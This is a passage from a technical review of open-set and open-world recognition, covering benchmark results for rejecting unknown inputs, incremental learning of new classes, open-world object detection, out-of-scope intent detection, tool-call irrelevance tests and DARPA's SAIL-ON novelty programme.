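| GHOST | 0.991; 71.4 | 0.889; 30.3 | 0.886; 20.1 |

Without rejection, the same networks correctly classify 77.4 percent of known inputs in P1, 74.0 percent in P2 and 85.7 percent in P3. With GHOST, keeping false acceptances of far unknowns at 1 percent therefore lowers this accuracy by only 6 points. For near unknowns, every method rejects more than half of the inputs that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

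OpenMax performs about as well as the newer methods in P1, worse than they do in P2, and no better than softmax in P3. Bendale and Boult had warned that it would miss unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. In P3, every method designed to improve on softmax does worse than softmax at 1 percent false acceptance, although three have a higher AUROC. The table doesn't report variation between training runs on ImageNet, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.

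A stricter limit on false acceptance makes the gap between far and near unknowns much wider. At 0.1 percent false acceptance, GHOST correctly classifies 44.9 percent of known inputs in P1, 10.3 percent in P2 and 2.3 percent in P3. AUOSCR obscures much of the effect of a stricter limit. In P1, it rises only from 0.756 with softmax to 0.771 with GHOST, while correct classification at 0.1 percent false acceptance nearly doubles, from 22.7 to 44.9 percent.

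Softmax has a higher AUROC in P3 than in P2, although P3 is meant to be the hardest division. The divisions have different known classes, which may partly explain this. WordNet distance is also only a rough guide to how similar two classes look to a network.

### Training on known unknowns

The ImageNet divisions also include classes that can serve as known unknowns in training. The simplest way to use them is the old method of adding one extra class for everything else. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared this with Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, which trains the network to give known unknowns feature vectors of almost zero length.

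On small datasets, all three methods helped considerably. On ImageNet, the extra class worked best. Combined with GHOST, it raised correct classification at 1 percent false acceptance from 71.4 to 74.8 percent in P1, from 30.3 to 40.1 percent in P2, and from 20.1 to 25.4 percent in P3. Objectosphere combined with PostMax lowered the same measure from 17.7 to 11.4 percent in P3.

Van den Bergh and colleagues call the underlying problem magnitude collapse. When a known unknown closely resembles a known class, a method that shortens the feature vectors of one also shortens those of the other. They tested this with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as known unknowns. A handwritten "l" can look exactly like a 1. Standard training correctly classified at least 94 percent of 1s at the chosen threshold with all five scores. With Objectosphere, the figure ranged from 58 to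 89 percent, depending on the score. Using an extra class doesn't push feature vectors to be short, because the network needs long ones to assign images to that class with confidence. But the figure could still fall with this method, ranging from 67 to 95 percent.

In P2 and P3, the known unknowns also resemble the real unknowns, so the extra class might help much less with an unknown class that is quite different from the known unknowns.

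### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Pretraining on a large image collection gives a network richer features, but the gap between near and far unknowns remains. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested MAE-H, a large network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, with ImageNet as the known classes. The table shows AUROC for unknown classes from ImageNet-21K-P. The nearest-neighbour method scores an input by its distance to the closest training examples.

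| Method | Far unknowns | Near unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Maximum raw score | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GHOST | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The maximum raw score does worse than softmax here, contrary to the earlier advice. Nearest neighbours is the best method for far unknowns but the worst of these four for near ones, so averaging the two results would hide its weakness. Rabinowitz and colleagues also report FPR95, which usually means the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of known ones. By that definition, GHOST falsely accepts 58 percent of far unknowns and 62 percent of near ones.

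Bhatti and colleagues tested the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text, on their six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes. They left CLIP's features unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on the known classes. They did the same with ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on ImageNet. With softmax scores, AUROC was 0.84 for CLIP and 0.60 for ResNet-50. With nearest neighbours, it was 0.88 for CLIP and 0.53 for ResNet-50, barely better than guessing.

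Bhatti and colleagues use FPR95 the other way round, for the share of known inputs the system rejects when it rejects 95 percent of unknown ones. The lowest rate was 37.6 percent for CLIP and 84.7 percent for ResNet-50.

It is unclear how much of CLIP's advantage concerns classes that are really unknown. Its web training data almost certainly included many captioned pictures of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, so those classes were new only to the final layer. The comparison may also overstate the importance of pretraining. On a similar CIFAR-10 test with six known and four unknown classes, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch and got an AUROC of 0.92 with softmax, higher than any of the CLIP results. Freezing the features and training only one layer may have lowered the pretrained networks' scores.

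CLIP can also classify without any further training. A user supplies a list of labels, and the model chooses the one whose text best matches the picture. This doesn't solve open-set recognition, because the user can write any label but the model still chooses from a finite list. If the labels are "hammerhead" and "great white", a picture of a tiger shark gets one of the two, as it would from a closed-set classifier. Adding "tiger shark" solves that case only because the user thought of it. Adding "something else" recreates the "other" class with a vague phrase in place of examples, and no photograph matches that phrase particularly well. The model could reject pictures that match every label poorly, but that again requires a score and a threshold, with the same two errors.

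### Face identification and base rates

Face identification is a widely used open-set task. The known classes are the people in a gallery, each with at least one stored photograph, and the person in front of the camera may not be among them. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) lists three errors: false acceptance, false rejection and misidentification, in which the system confuses one person in the gallery with another.

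The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a large public evaluation of face identification software that includes searches for people who are not in the gallery. NIST fixes the rate at which these searches return a false match, then measures how often the software fails to find people who are in the gallery. This is the same idea as measuring correct classification at a fixed false-acceptance rate.

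Even a low false-acceptance rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system detects 90 percent of those on the list and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the rest. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 percent of alerts are correct. The false-acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent for half of the alerts to be correct.

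Suppose the same system, with the same threshold, is tested on 1,000 people from the watchlist and 1,000 strangers. It produces 900 true alerts and about one false alert, so more than 99.8 percent of alerts are correct. The error rates and AUROC are the same in both settings, and only the proportion of strangers differs. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), open-set tests typically contain equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. This balance makes a watchlist's alerts look more reliable than they are in the street example. Erlygin and colleagues' probability model explicitly includes the proportion of strangers as β, which is 0.9999 in the street example and 0.5 in the balanced test.

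When unknown inputs are rare, the same effect can make most rejections false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are near unknowns and a system performs as GHOST did on MAE-H, falsely rejecting 5 percent of known inputs and falsely accepting 62 percent of unknown ones. It would reject 38 unknown inputs and 495 known ones, so about 7 percent of the rejected inputs would be unknown.

### Unknowns that nobody thought of

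A withheld class is unknown to the classifier, but someone had to name it and collect and label examples of it to build the test. Results on such classes may not predict how a system will handle unknowns that its designers did not choose.

Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They used recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. In each round, they trained on three of four common seizure types and withheld the fourth. They then tested seven scores on the withheld type and on four rare types that never appeared in training. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.58 for the withheld types and from 0.55 to 0.66 for the rare ones.

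Performance on the withheld types was also a poor guide to which score would work best on rare ones. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from class averages while allowing for the spread of the features, had the lowest AUROC on withheld types (0.54) and the highest on rare ones (0.66). The energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum raw score, had the highest AUROC on withheld types (0.58) and reached 0.64 on rare ones. These differences are too small to rank the scores reliably, because results varied about as much between repetitions with different patients.

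The test also can't fully separate new seizure types from new patients, because no patient with a rare seizure type was in the training data. When Bakhtiarvand and colleagues withheld one of the common types, the energy score's AUROC was 0.60 for patients absent from training and 0.51 for patients whose other seizures were included. At least for that type, part of the apparent success may have come from detecting new patients. Doctors had also already named and labelled even the rare types.

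Adding more images of the withheld classes does little to show whether a system will reject other unknown classes, because the evidence depends mainly on the number of classes. Suppose a system rejects all 20 classes in a test. If those classes were a random sample of the ones it will meet later, the result would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with failure on up to 14 percent of future classes (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05), however many images of each class were tested. Even this weak conclusion requires random sampling, which is impossible for classes that nobody has thought of.

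## Experiments in which the system learns the classes it rejected

The benchmark tests described so far end when a system rejects an input. An open-world learning system then adds new classes, and it can fail in more ways because each addition changes which later inputs it accepts.

### The definition of open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult define an open-world recognition system by its parts:

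- a recognition function that scores each input for every known class, with a novelty detector that uses the scores to decide whether to reject the input;
- a labelling process that assigns classes to the rejected inputs;
- an incremental learner that adds a scoring function for each new class.

Every scoring function, including those the system adds later, must limit open-space risk. Otherwise, a system could begin with well-bounded classes and then learn a new class as everything above 0, which would accept many later unknown inputs.

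Bendale and Boult write that all of these steps would ideally be automatic, but they assume that people supply the labels. The system can detect that a photograph fits none of its classes, but not that it shows a tiger shark. For an agent, a ruling by the principal could serve as the label. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) adds the task of choosing which rejected inputs to label.

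### The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm

Bendale and Boult's own system, Nearest Non-Outlier, extends an older classifier that represents each class by the average of its training examples and assigns every input to the nearest average. Nearest Non-Outlier adds a radius, which is the same for all classes. The score of an input for a class is

score = constant × (1 − distance to the class average / radius)

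which is positive inside the radius and negative outside it. The system picks the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is not positive. Distances are taken after a linear transformation that brings images of the same class closer together, a step that the two theorems on open-space risk allow for. The system learns the transformation from its starting classes and tunes the radius by treating some of them as unknown. Both then stay fixed. To add a class, the system only has to average the new examples and store the result.

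Suppose there is one feature, the class averages are 0 for hammerheads and 10 for great whites, and the radius is 3. Leaving out the constant, an input at 2 scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for hammerhead, so the system accepts it. An input at 5 scores −0.67 for both classes, so the system rejects it. People then label a group of rejected inputs centred on 5 as tiger sharks. Every input strictly between 2 and 8 is now within the radius of the new average.

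| Input | Before the new class | After the new class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hammerhead | Hammerhead |
| 2.7 | Hammerhead | Tiger shark |
| 3.5 | Rejected | Tiger shark |
| 5 | Rejected | Tiger shark |
| 7.2 | Great white | Tiger shark |
| 14 | Rejected | Rejected |

The new label applies beyond the inputs that people looked at, covering the whole range from 3 to 7, which the system used to reject, and half a unit that previously belonged to each of the older classes.

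The labelled tiger sharks might all lie between 4.9 and 5.1, but their class gets the same radius as any other. If open space begins 0.5 from the nearest training example, 4.8 of the 6 units within the radius are open space, so the risk is 0.8. The definition requires this risk to be limited for each new class, but tuning the radius on the starting classes doesn't ensure that.

### The ImageNet experiment

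Bendale and Boult used the 2010 edition of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. They chose 500 classes for the system to learn and left the other 500 unknown. In one series of tests, the system started with 50 known classes and added 50 at a time until it reached 200. In another, it started with 200 and added 100 at a time until it reached 500. At each stage, the test included images from 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes.

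In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Nearest Non-Outlier improved on the version without rejection by almost 74 percent. Results varied by about 1 percent between repetitions. The gain is presumably relative, and the version without rejection is easy to beat because it gets every unknown image wrong. Suppose half of the test images are unknown and that version correctly labels 30 percent of the known ones. Its overall accuracy would be 15 percent, and a 74 percent gain would put Nearest Non-Outlier at about 26 percent, below the 50 percent that a system would score by rejecting every image.

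The image features are also dated, and none came from a deep network. Bendale and Boult used SIFT descriptors, which record the directions of brightness changes in small patches of a picture, and sorted them into 1,000 types. They repeated the experiment on the 2012 edition with SIFT and two other kinds of hand-designed feature, and the methods ranked in the same order each time.

The initial training in the experiment took 15 hours with 50 classes and 22 hours with 200, while adding each later class took little time on average.

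### The Extreme Value Machine

A single radius suits some classes better than others. The Extreme Value Machine instead gives each training example its own region, whose size depends on how close other classes come. For each example, the system takes half the distance to each of the nearest examples from other classes and fits a Weibull curve to these values. The probability that an input at distance d belongs with the example is then

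exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where λ and κ come from the fit. With λ at 2.5 and κ at 4, it is 0.97 at distance 1, 0.37 at 2.5 and 0.001 at 4. A class's probability is the highest among its examples, or the average of the few highest, and the system rejects an input if no class reaches a threshold.

If a hammerhead example lies at 0 and the nearest examples of other classes lie around 10, the hammerhead's region extends to about 5. If tiger shark examples are then added around 5, refitting the curve shrinks that region to about 2.5. Rudd and colleagues note that new classes can alter the models of earlier ones.

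To save memory, the system drops any example that a stored example of the same class already covers with a probability of at least 0.5. On ImageNet, the number of stored examples still grew with every batch, from 16,309 of 64,817 after the first 50 classes to 74,845 of 255,224 after 200. Nearest Non-Outlier would have stored 200 averages at that point.

In this experiment, Rudd and colleagues started with 50 classes, added more until there were 200, and tested with up to 200 unknown classes. They replaced SIFT with features from AlexNet, the network used in the OpenMax experiment. The Extreme Value Machine had higher accuracy and F-measure than Nearest Non-Outlier at every stage. A third method had learned fewer than 40 examples after 24 hours and at that rate would have needed about 18 years to finish.

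The comparison may have a weakness. If Rudd and colleagues used the standard AlexNet, which was trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network had already learned its features partly from the classes that were treated as unknown.

Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, cut training time by a factor of 28 by refitting only the parts of the model that new data affects. They also strictly limited the model's size, and report an accuracy gain of about 12 percent on image classification and face recognition.

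### Open-world object detection

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) extended the problem to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. A detector must also learn what counts as background. Its training photographs may contain unlabelled zebras, which ordinary training treats as background. The detector can therefore miss an unknown object entirely or mislabel it.

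Their system, ORE, modifies a standard detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object of any kind and then labels them. It works as follows:

1. In training, ORE takes the proposed regions that look most like objects but overlap no labelled object, and uses them as examples of "unknown".
2. It pulls the features of each class toward a class average and pushes them away from the other averages, including the one for "unknown".
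3. It computes an energy from the raw scores, −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), which is low when a known class scores highly. It fits one Weibull curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, and labels an object unknown if the curve for unknown objects fits better.
4. After learning new classes, it trains again on a small stored set with at least 50 examples of each class.

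The test divides 80 classes into four tasks of 20, and classes count as unknown until the detector reaches their task. After the first task, the standard detector had labelled unknown objects as known 13,396 times, and ORE had done so 8,234 times. A detector trained with labels for the unknown classes still made 7,080 such errors. On known classes, the standard detector and ORE both scored about 56 percent in mean average precision, which covers both finding objects and labelling them. ORE's remaining errors included labelling a giraffe, a typical near unknown, as "horse".

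Most of ORE's advantage came from the energy step. Without it, ORE made 12,064 false acceptances and achieved only about a quarter of the full improvement. The energy step needs a validation set in which people have labelled unknown objects, which a system in use would not have. Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, say that this produced "misleading gains". *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also kept training its network on the validation set. With the network frozen instead, precision on known classes fell from 58.45 to 53.96 percent, and ORE labelled many known objects as unknown. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) leaves out the energy step when it compares ORE with other detectors.

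Zhao and colleagues also found faults in the test images. Some came from a collection with labels for only 20 classes, so a correctly detected traffic light counted as a false positive. Others were near-duplicates. Their replacement benchmark uses images with more complete labels, removes duplicates and keeps unknown classes out of the training and validation labels.

Detectors now find more unknown objects, but they still miss most of them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *NEST* that, in one test, their base detector correctly located 61 percent of unknown objects and labelled them unknown, but then dropped them from its final list because background regions scored higher. They added a component that predicts how well a box fits an object of any kind, and kept the 100 best boxes in each image. The new detector found and labelled as unknown 29.8 to 43.5 percent of the unknown objects,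 depending on the test, compared with 13.2 to 31.9 percent for the strongest earlier detectors. Part of the gain came from devoting more of the 100 boxes to unknown objects. When the detectors used equal numbers of boxes for unknown objects, the new one still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many.

*Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reports a method that found 19 to 24 percentage points more of the unknown objects in aerial photographs than the best competing methods did. In separate tests of adding classes, the method's overall precision was 1.7 and 4.9 points higher than that of the detector it builds on.

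### Catastrophic forgetting

When ORE's standard detector learned its second group of 20 classes, its precision on the first 20 fell from 56.16 to 4.08 percent, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a neural network uses the same weights for all its classes, and training only on new classes doesn't penalize changes that ruin its performance on the old ones.

Training again on stored examples repaired most of the damage. It brought the standard detector back to 51.09 percent on the old classes, and ORE reached 52.37. Joseph and colleagues also varied the number of stored examples:

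| Stored examples per class | Precision on old classes | Precision on new classes | Unknown objects labelled as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 26.8% | 9,268 |
| 10 | 46.8% | 24.3% | 8,211 |
| 50 | 52.4% | 25.6% | 7,772 |
| 100 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 11,065 |
| 400 | 53.2% | 26.1% | 11,461 |

Ten examples per class prevent most of the forgetting, and using more than 50 adds little. The last column is harder to interpret because false acceptances rise by over 40 percent between 50 and 100 examples, although precision hardly changes. A test with only old and new classes would not have shown this increase.

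Some designers can't keep old examples, for instance because the pictures are private. *REAL-OW* (2026) describes a detector that stores no old examples and learns new classes through low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to a network instead of all its weights.

Nearest Non-Outlier avoids this kind of forgetting because its features and old averages never change. But a transformation learned from 50 classes may separate the 200th class poorly. New classes can also take inputs from old ones, as happened with the hammerhead at 2.7 in the example.

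### Grouping rejected inputs without labels

Category discovery divides the rejected inputs into new classes before anyone labels them. The simplest approach is to group inputs whose features lie close together. For example, rejected inputs with feature values of 4.8, 5 and 5.2 would form one group, and those with values of 19.9 and 20.1 another. A person could then label each group instead of each input, though a mistake would affect the whole group.

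The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) describes UC-OWOD, a detector that judges whether pairs of unknown objects are similar and then refines the resulting groups. The 2023 comparison that left out ORE's energy step also left out this refinement, for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues point out that some methods fix the number of groups in advance, and that the groups have no names until an evaluator matches them to the true classes. A good score then means that the groups agree with labels the system didn't have.

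Similarity also isn't enough to decide whether tiger sharks need their own group, because the beach patrol and the wildlife survey would answer differently. Albino great whites might cluster tightly and look like a new class to either organization.

Zhang and colleagues assign unknown objects to broader categories that people have already named. Their system builds a region for "animal" from known classes such as dogs and giraffes, and widens it to leave room for other animals. In training, it hides one class at a time, so that it learns to place a giraffe under "animal" when it has no giraffe class. It can then label a zebra "animal" without having learned zebras. The system was more accurate than four existing methods when all were given the same detected objects.

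### Assistants that add a user's own concepts

*TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applies open-world learning to an assistant that works with text and pictures. The classes are a user's own things, such as a blue cup or a puppy called Timi. Earlier assistants required the user to register each one. This assistant, TAME-O, learns them from conversation and classifies each as new or already known without a human label.

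TAME-O stores what it learns about each concept and when it learned it. When the user mentions something, the system compares the text and picture with its memories of each concept, giving recent memories more weight. It then passes the best candidates and the recent conversation to a language model, which chooses an existing concept or creates a new one.

Suppose the memory of Timi has three entries. A new picture has a similarity of 0.4 to the oldest, 0.6 to the next and 1.6 to the latest, which shows Timi after a haircut. The plain average is 0.87. With a decay setting of 3, the formula gives the entries weights of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the weighted average is 1.25. The higher average makes Timi more likely to be among the candidates.

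Hong and colleagues describe what happens when the model chooses wrongly. If it mistakes a new dog for Timi (a false acceptance), facts about the new dog accumulate under Timi's name. If it mistakes Timi for a new dog (a false rejection), Timi's history splits between two entries, which they call "concept fission". To repair such splits, the system periodically compares all its concepts and considers merging the most similar pairs. Merging doesn't separate facts about two dogs already stored under one name.

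### Mistakes that labelling doesn't correct

Some rejected inputs belong to known classes, and labeling them correctly may change Nearest Non-Outlier's decisions very little. Suppose the system accepts inputs within 3 of a class's average, the average of 99 hammerheads is 0, and a rejected input at 5 is an unusual hammerhead. Including it moves the average only to 0.05, so the system would still reject the next one like it. It would take 67 such examples to move the average to about 2.02, where the system would accept them, but it would then reject ordinary hammerheads below −0.98. The Extreme Value Machine handles this case better because it gives the new example its own region.

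A wrong label can do more damage than the original rejection. Suppose the inputs around 5 are great whites in murky water, and someone labels them tiger sharks. The system then accepts everything between 2.5 and 7.5 as a tiger shark. It no longer rejects these inputs, so it doesn't send them to anyone who could notice the mistake.

Labelling errors do the most harm when a new class has few examples. If three examples lie at 5 and a fourth, wrongly labelled, lies at 9, the average of the class moves to 6. With 99 examples at 5 and the same error, it moves only to 5.04. Rudd and colleagues argue that a small number of mislabelled examples has little effect on the Extreme Value Machine, because it fits each curve to many neighbours. This argument is most convincing where examples are dense. A rejected input usually comes from a sparse area, where a wrongly labelled example would have few close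 neighbours to limit the size of its region.

TAME-O's preference for recent memories adds a further risk. In the example, the latest entry has two thirds of the total weight, so if it showed another dog, it would outweigh the two correct entries combined.

### The cost of labels

When unknown inputs are rare, people may spend most of their time labelling rejected inputs that belong to known classes. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, they would label about 14 rejected inputs for each unknown one they found. The other labels could still help the system learn unusual members of known classes.

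Active learning aims to reduce the amount of labelling by having people label only the most useful inputs, often those the classifier is least sure about. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, argue that many of these uncertain inputs belong to unknown classes, so labelling them is wasted effort in their setting. Their system first filters out inputs with high energy as probably unknown, then ranks the rest by how much a label would help. Open-world learning would instead keep the filtered inputs, because a system could learn new classes from them. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the designer wants to add classes or only to improve the existing ones.

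A system may need only a few labeled examples to learn a new class. Bhatti and colleagues trained on seven CIFAR-10 classes, then added the other three one at a time, with 1, 5 or 10 examples each. The best of three methods reached 84.7 percent accuracy with 10 examples per class, and using more than 5 helped little. If the test contained equal numbers of images from all ten classes, a system that never learned the new ones could still have scored up to 70 percent. They used simplified versions of the three methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well the originals perform. They also tested rejection in a separate experiment, so the system didn't have to find the new classes before learning them.

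### What fixed schedules can measure

A fixed schedule gives every method the same classes in the same order, so researchers can measure how well each one retains old classes, how long an update takes and how much memory it needs. Such a schedule is less informative about the full cycle of rejecting, labelling and learning. In Bendale and Boult's experiment, the 500 classes that the system could learn were separate from the 500 that it was supposed to reject, so no class went from rejected to learned.

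In the object-detection tests, unknown classes later become known, but the dataset supplies their labels whether or not the detector found the objects. A detector that missed every zebra in one task would still receive the labelled zebras in the next. In deployment, people could label only the objects the detector flagged. At the rates Zhang and colleagues report, those would be fewer than half of the unknown objects, and probably the more conspicuous ones.

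The schedule also leaves fewer unknown classes to test after each task. ORE's false acceptances fell 19 percent, from 8,234 after the first task to 6,634 after the third, but the number of unknown classes in the test also fell, from 60 to 20. The lower count therefore doesn't show that ORE got better at rejecting unknown classes. None remained after the fourth task, so Joseph and colleagues could not measure false acceptance.

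The order in which the system learns the classes also matters. The standard schedules introduce most related classes together, so the system rarely encounters an unknown animal when it knows only some of the animals. Zhang and colleagues found that for at least 90 percent of unknown objects in one standard benchmark, and all of them in another, the most specific category their system could assign was "object". When they introduced the same 80 classes in random order, that share was 54 percent after the first task, 17 percent after the second and zero after the third.

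Finally, these schedules only add classes. If the insect scientists split a known family into species, they would have to relabel old examples and remove the family as a class. A system that had kept only the family's average could not recover the species from that average.

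## Experiments in which the system chooses actions

When a classifier's label selects an action, mistaking an unknown class for a known one makes the system do something nobody asked for, whereas labeling a tiger shark "great white" in a survey produces a wrong entry. Two groups of experiments study systems that act on their labels. In one, the known classes are the tasks an assistant can perform, and some requests fit none of them. In the other, the agent's surroundings change without warning while it works.

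### Requests that fit no action

Assistants for banking or travel often sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer" or "send a text", and each intent triggers an action. Most users don't know the list, so some of their requests fall outside it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for this case, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 supported requests, spread evenly over 150 intents in 10 domains, and 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents.

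Many of the unsupported requests are near unknowns. For example, the assistant can text the user's mother but can't create a contact for her. Crowd workers wrote all the requests, so a classifier can't recognize the unsupported ones by their style. Workers wrote some of the unsupported requests by mistake, while trying to write a request for a particular intent. They wrote others in response to prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69 percent of the responses to these prompts turned out to be unsupported requests, and sorting them took someone who knew all 150 intents well.

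Larson and colleagues compared three ways to reject requests. The first adds a 151st class and trains it on examples of unsupported requests. The second rejects a request when the classifier's probability is below a threshold. The third uses one classifier to decide whether a request is supported and another to choose the intent. The table shows results for BERT, a neural network that first learns to fill in missing words in text, and for Rasa, a platform for building assistants.

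| Classifier and method | Accuracy on supported requests | Unsupported requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class, 100 unsupported examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class, 250 unsupported examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, two stages, 250 unsupported examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Rasa, extra class, 250 unsupported examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

The study tested each system on 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported requests. Rasa rejected 66 percent of the unsupported requests, the highest rate of any system. BERT, trained with an extra class for unsupported requests and 100 examples of them, classified nearly 97 percent of the supported requests correctly, with about 140 mistakes, but accepted 597 of the unsupported ones. About 81 percent of its errors were therefore false acceptances.

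Accuracy on supported requests also did not reliably predict how well a system rejected unsupported ones. With the same 100 examples, Rasa and Google's DialogFlow had almost equal accuracy (91.5 and 91.7 percent), but Rasa rejected 45.3 percent of unsupported requests and DialogFlow only 14.0 percent.

The low rejection rates may partly result from how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value that scored best on validation data, where supported requests outnumber unsupported ones by 3,000 to 100. If every request counted equally, even a small rise in the false rejection rate would have outweighed a large fall in the false acceptance rate, which favours a permissive threshold. Yet Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error, because a user who is refused can rephrase the request.

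These results are for classifiers from 2019, not current language models, but the dataset is still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) evaluates a new method on it and on Banking77, a dataset whose 77 intents all concern banking.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

An assistant that can't reliably reject unsupported requests could at least pass doubtful ones to a person. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) estimates which of a classifier's decisions are likely to be wrong, without changing the classifier or its threshold. Its score, HolUE, accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. A clearly worded request may lie between two intents, such as ordering a car and checking the traffic, and a garbled request may land far from the intent it belongs to.

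To test the score, Erlygin and Zaytsev removed the most doubtful decisions first, up to half of the total, and measured how quickly performance on the rest improved. Their measure, the Prediction Rejection Ratio, is 0 for removal in random order and 1 for an order that puts every error first. On CLINC150, with false acceptance at 10 percent, HolUE reached 0.73, compared with 0.52 for a score based only on the clarity of the text and 0.15 for distance from the threshold. With false acceptance at 50 percent, HolUE's lead nearly disappeared, at 0.60 against 0.59 for distance from the threshold. This fits their account of the two kinds of doubt, because a stricter threshold causes more false rejections, which the clarity of the text helps to predict.

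In later work, Erlygin and colleagues found a weakness in the quantities that HolUE combines. These quantities measure how far the evidence moves the class probabilities from their starting values, which is not the same as the chance of a wrong decision. Suppose three classes start out equally likely. One request ends with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first looks more certain because its probabilities moved farther from their starting values, by 0.41 against 0.15 on HolUE's measure. But choosing the most probable class would be wrong 50 percent of the time for the first request and 40 percent for the second.

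HolUE corrects for this with a small network trained on known errors. MPRisk, its replacement, estimates the errors directly. For an accepted request, it sums two probabilities: that the request is unknown, and that it belongs to a different known class. For a rejected request, it uses the probability that the request belongs to any known class, plus a penalty if the text was too unclear to place. MPRisk clearly outperformed HolUE on five of nine image, audio and text benchmarks, by up to 0.19. The designer still has to set the weights of these terms on validation data, so the weights could be unsuitable for a new kind of unsupported request.

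### Declining to call a tool

A language-model agent usually has no training examples for each action. Its developer describes the available tools in the prompt, and the list can change from one request to the next, so the agent has to work out from the descriptions whether a request fits any tool.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public comparison of how well language models use tools, includes irrelevance tests, in which the model receives a request and one or more tools that can't fulfil it. The correct response is to call none of them, and any call is a false acceptance. For example, an agent with tools for finding and booking flights should not use either when a user asks for a hotel. A model that never called a tool would pass every irrelevance test, so the score is informative only alongside tests in which a tool does fit.

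This setting is harder to score than CLINC150 because it is less clear which requests a tool covers than which requests belong to an intent. A request to fly "sometime next week" fits the booking tool but lacks a date. Refusing would be a false rejection, and booking an arbitrary day would be worse. The best response is to ask for the date, but a test that records only "call" or "no call" scores this the same as refusing.

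### The SAIL-ON programme

Even when a user's request is familiar, an agent can fail because the world no longer matches its assumptions. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), organized much of the research on this problem. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates an agent's assumptions about other agents, the environment or their interactions. It says that open-set classifiers can detect letters added to a collection of digits but don't deal with changes in the environment, task or goals. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

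DARPA also objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. SAIL-ON therefore had one group write software that introduced changes into a game or simulator, while another built agents without knowing what the changes would be. Somebody had still thought of these changes, as with the withheld classes in image benchmarks, but the agents' designers could not prepare for specific ones.

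The teams agreed on a hierarchy to cover different kinds of change. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists its eight levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard versions. Testbeds for this research include *NovPhy* (2023), which uses physics puzzles in the style of Angry Birds, and *NovelGym* (2024), for agents that combine planning with learning.

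### False alarms, delay and recovery

A SAIL-ON trial starts with normal episodes. The evaluators then introduce an unannounced change that stays in place until the end of the trial. DARPA asked for separate measures of whether the agent identifies the change and how well it acts afterwards. Both measures depend on how much the agent has seen since the change, which in DARPA's example is the number of poker hands it has played since sevens became wild.

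An agent that reports a change before there is one raises a false alarm, which corresponds to a false rejection in open-set recognition. Missing a change corresponds to a false acceptance, since the agent treats an unfamiliar world as the one it knows. If the agent detects the change, evaluators can also measure the delay. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts the delay from when the change first becomes observable. Suppose the rent on one Monopoly property changes in game 40, nobody lands there until game 43, and the agent reports a change in game 46. The delay is three games, counted from game 43. A more sensitive detector would usually shorten the delay but raise more false alarms.

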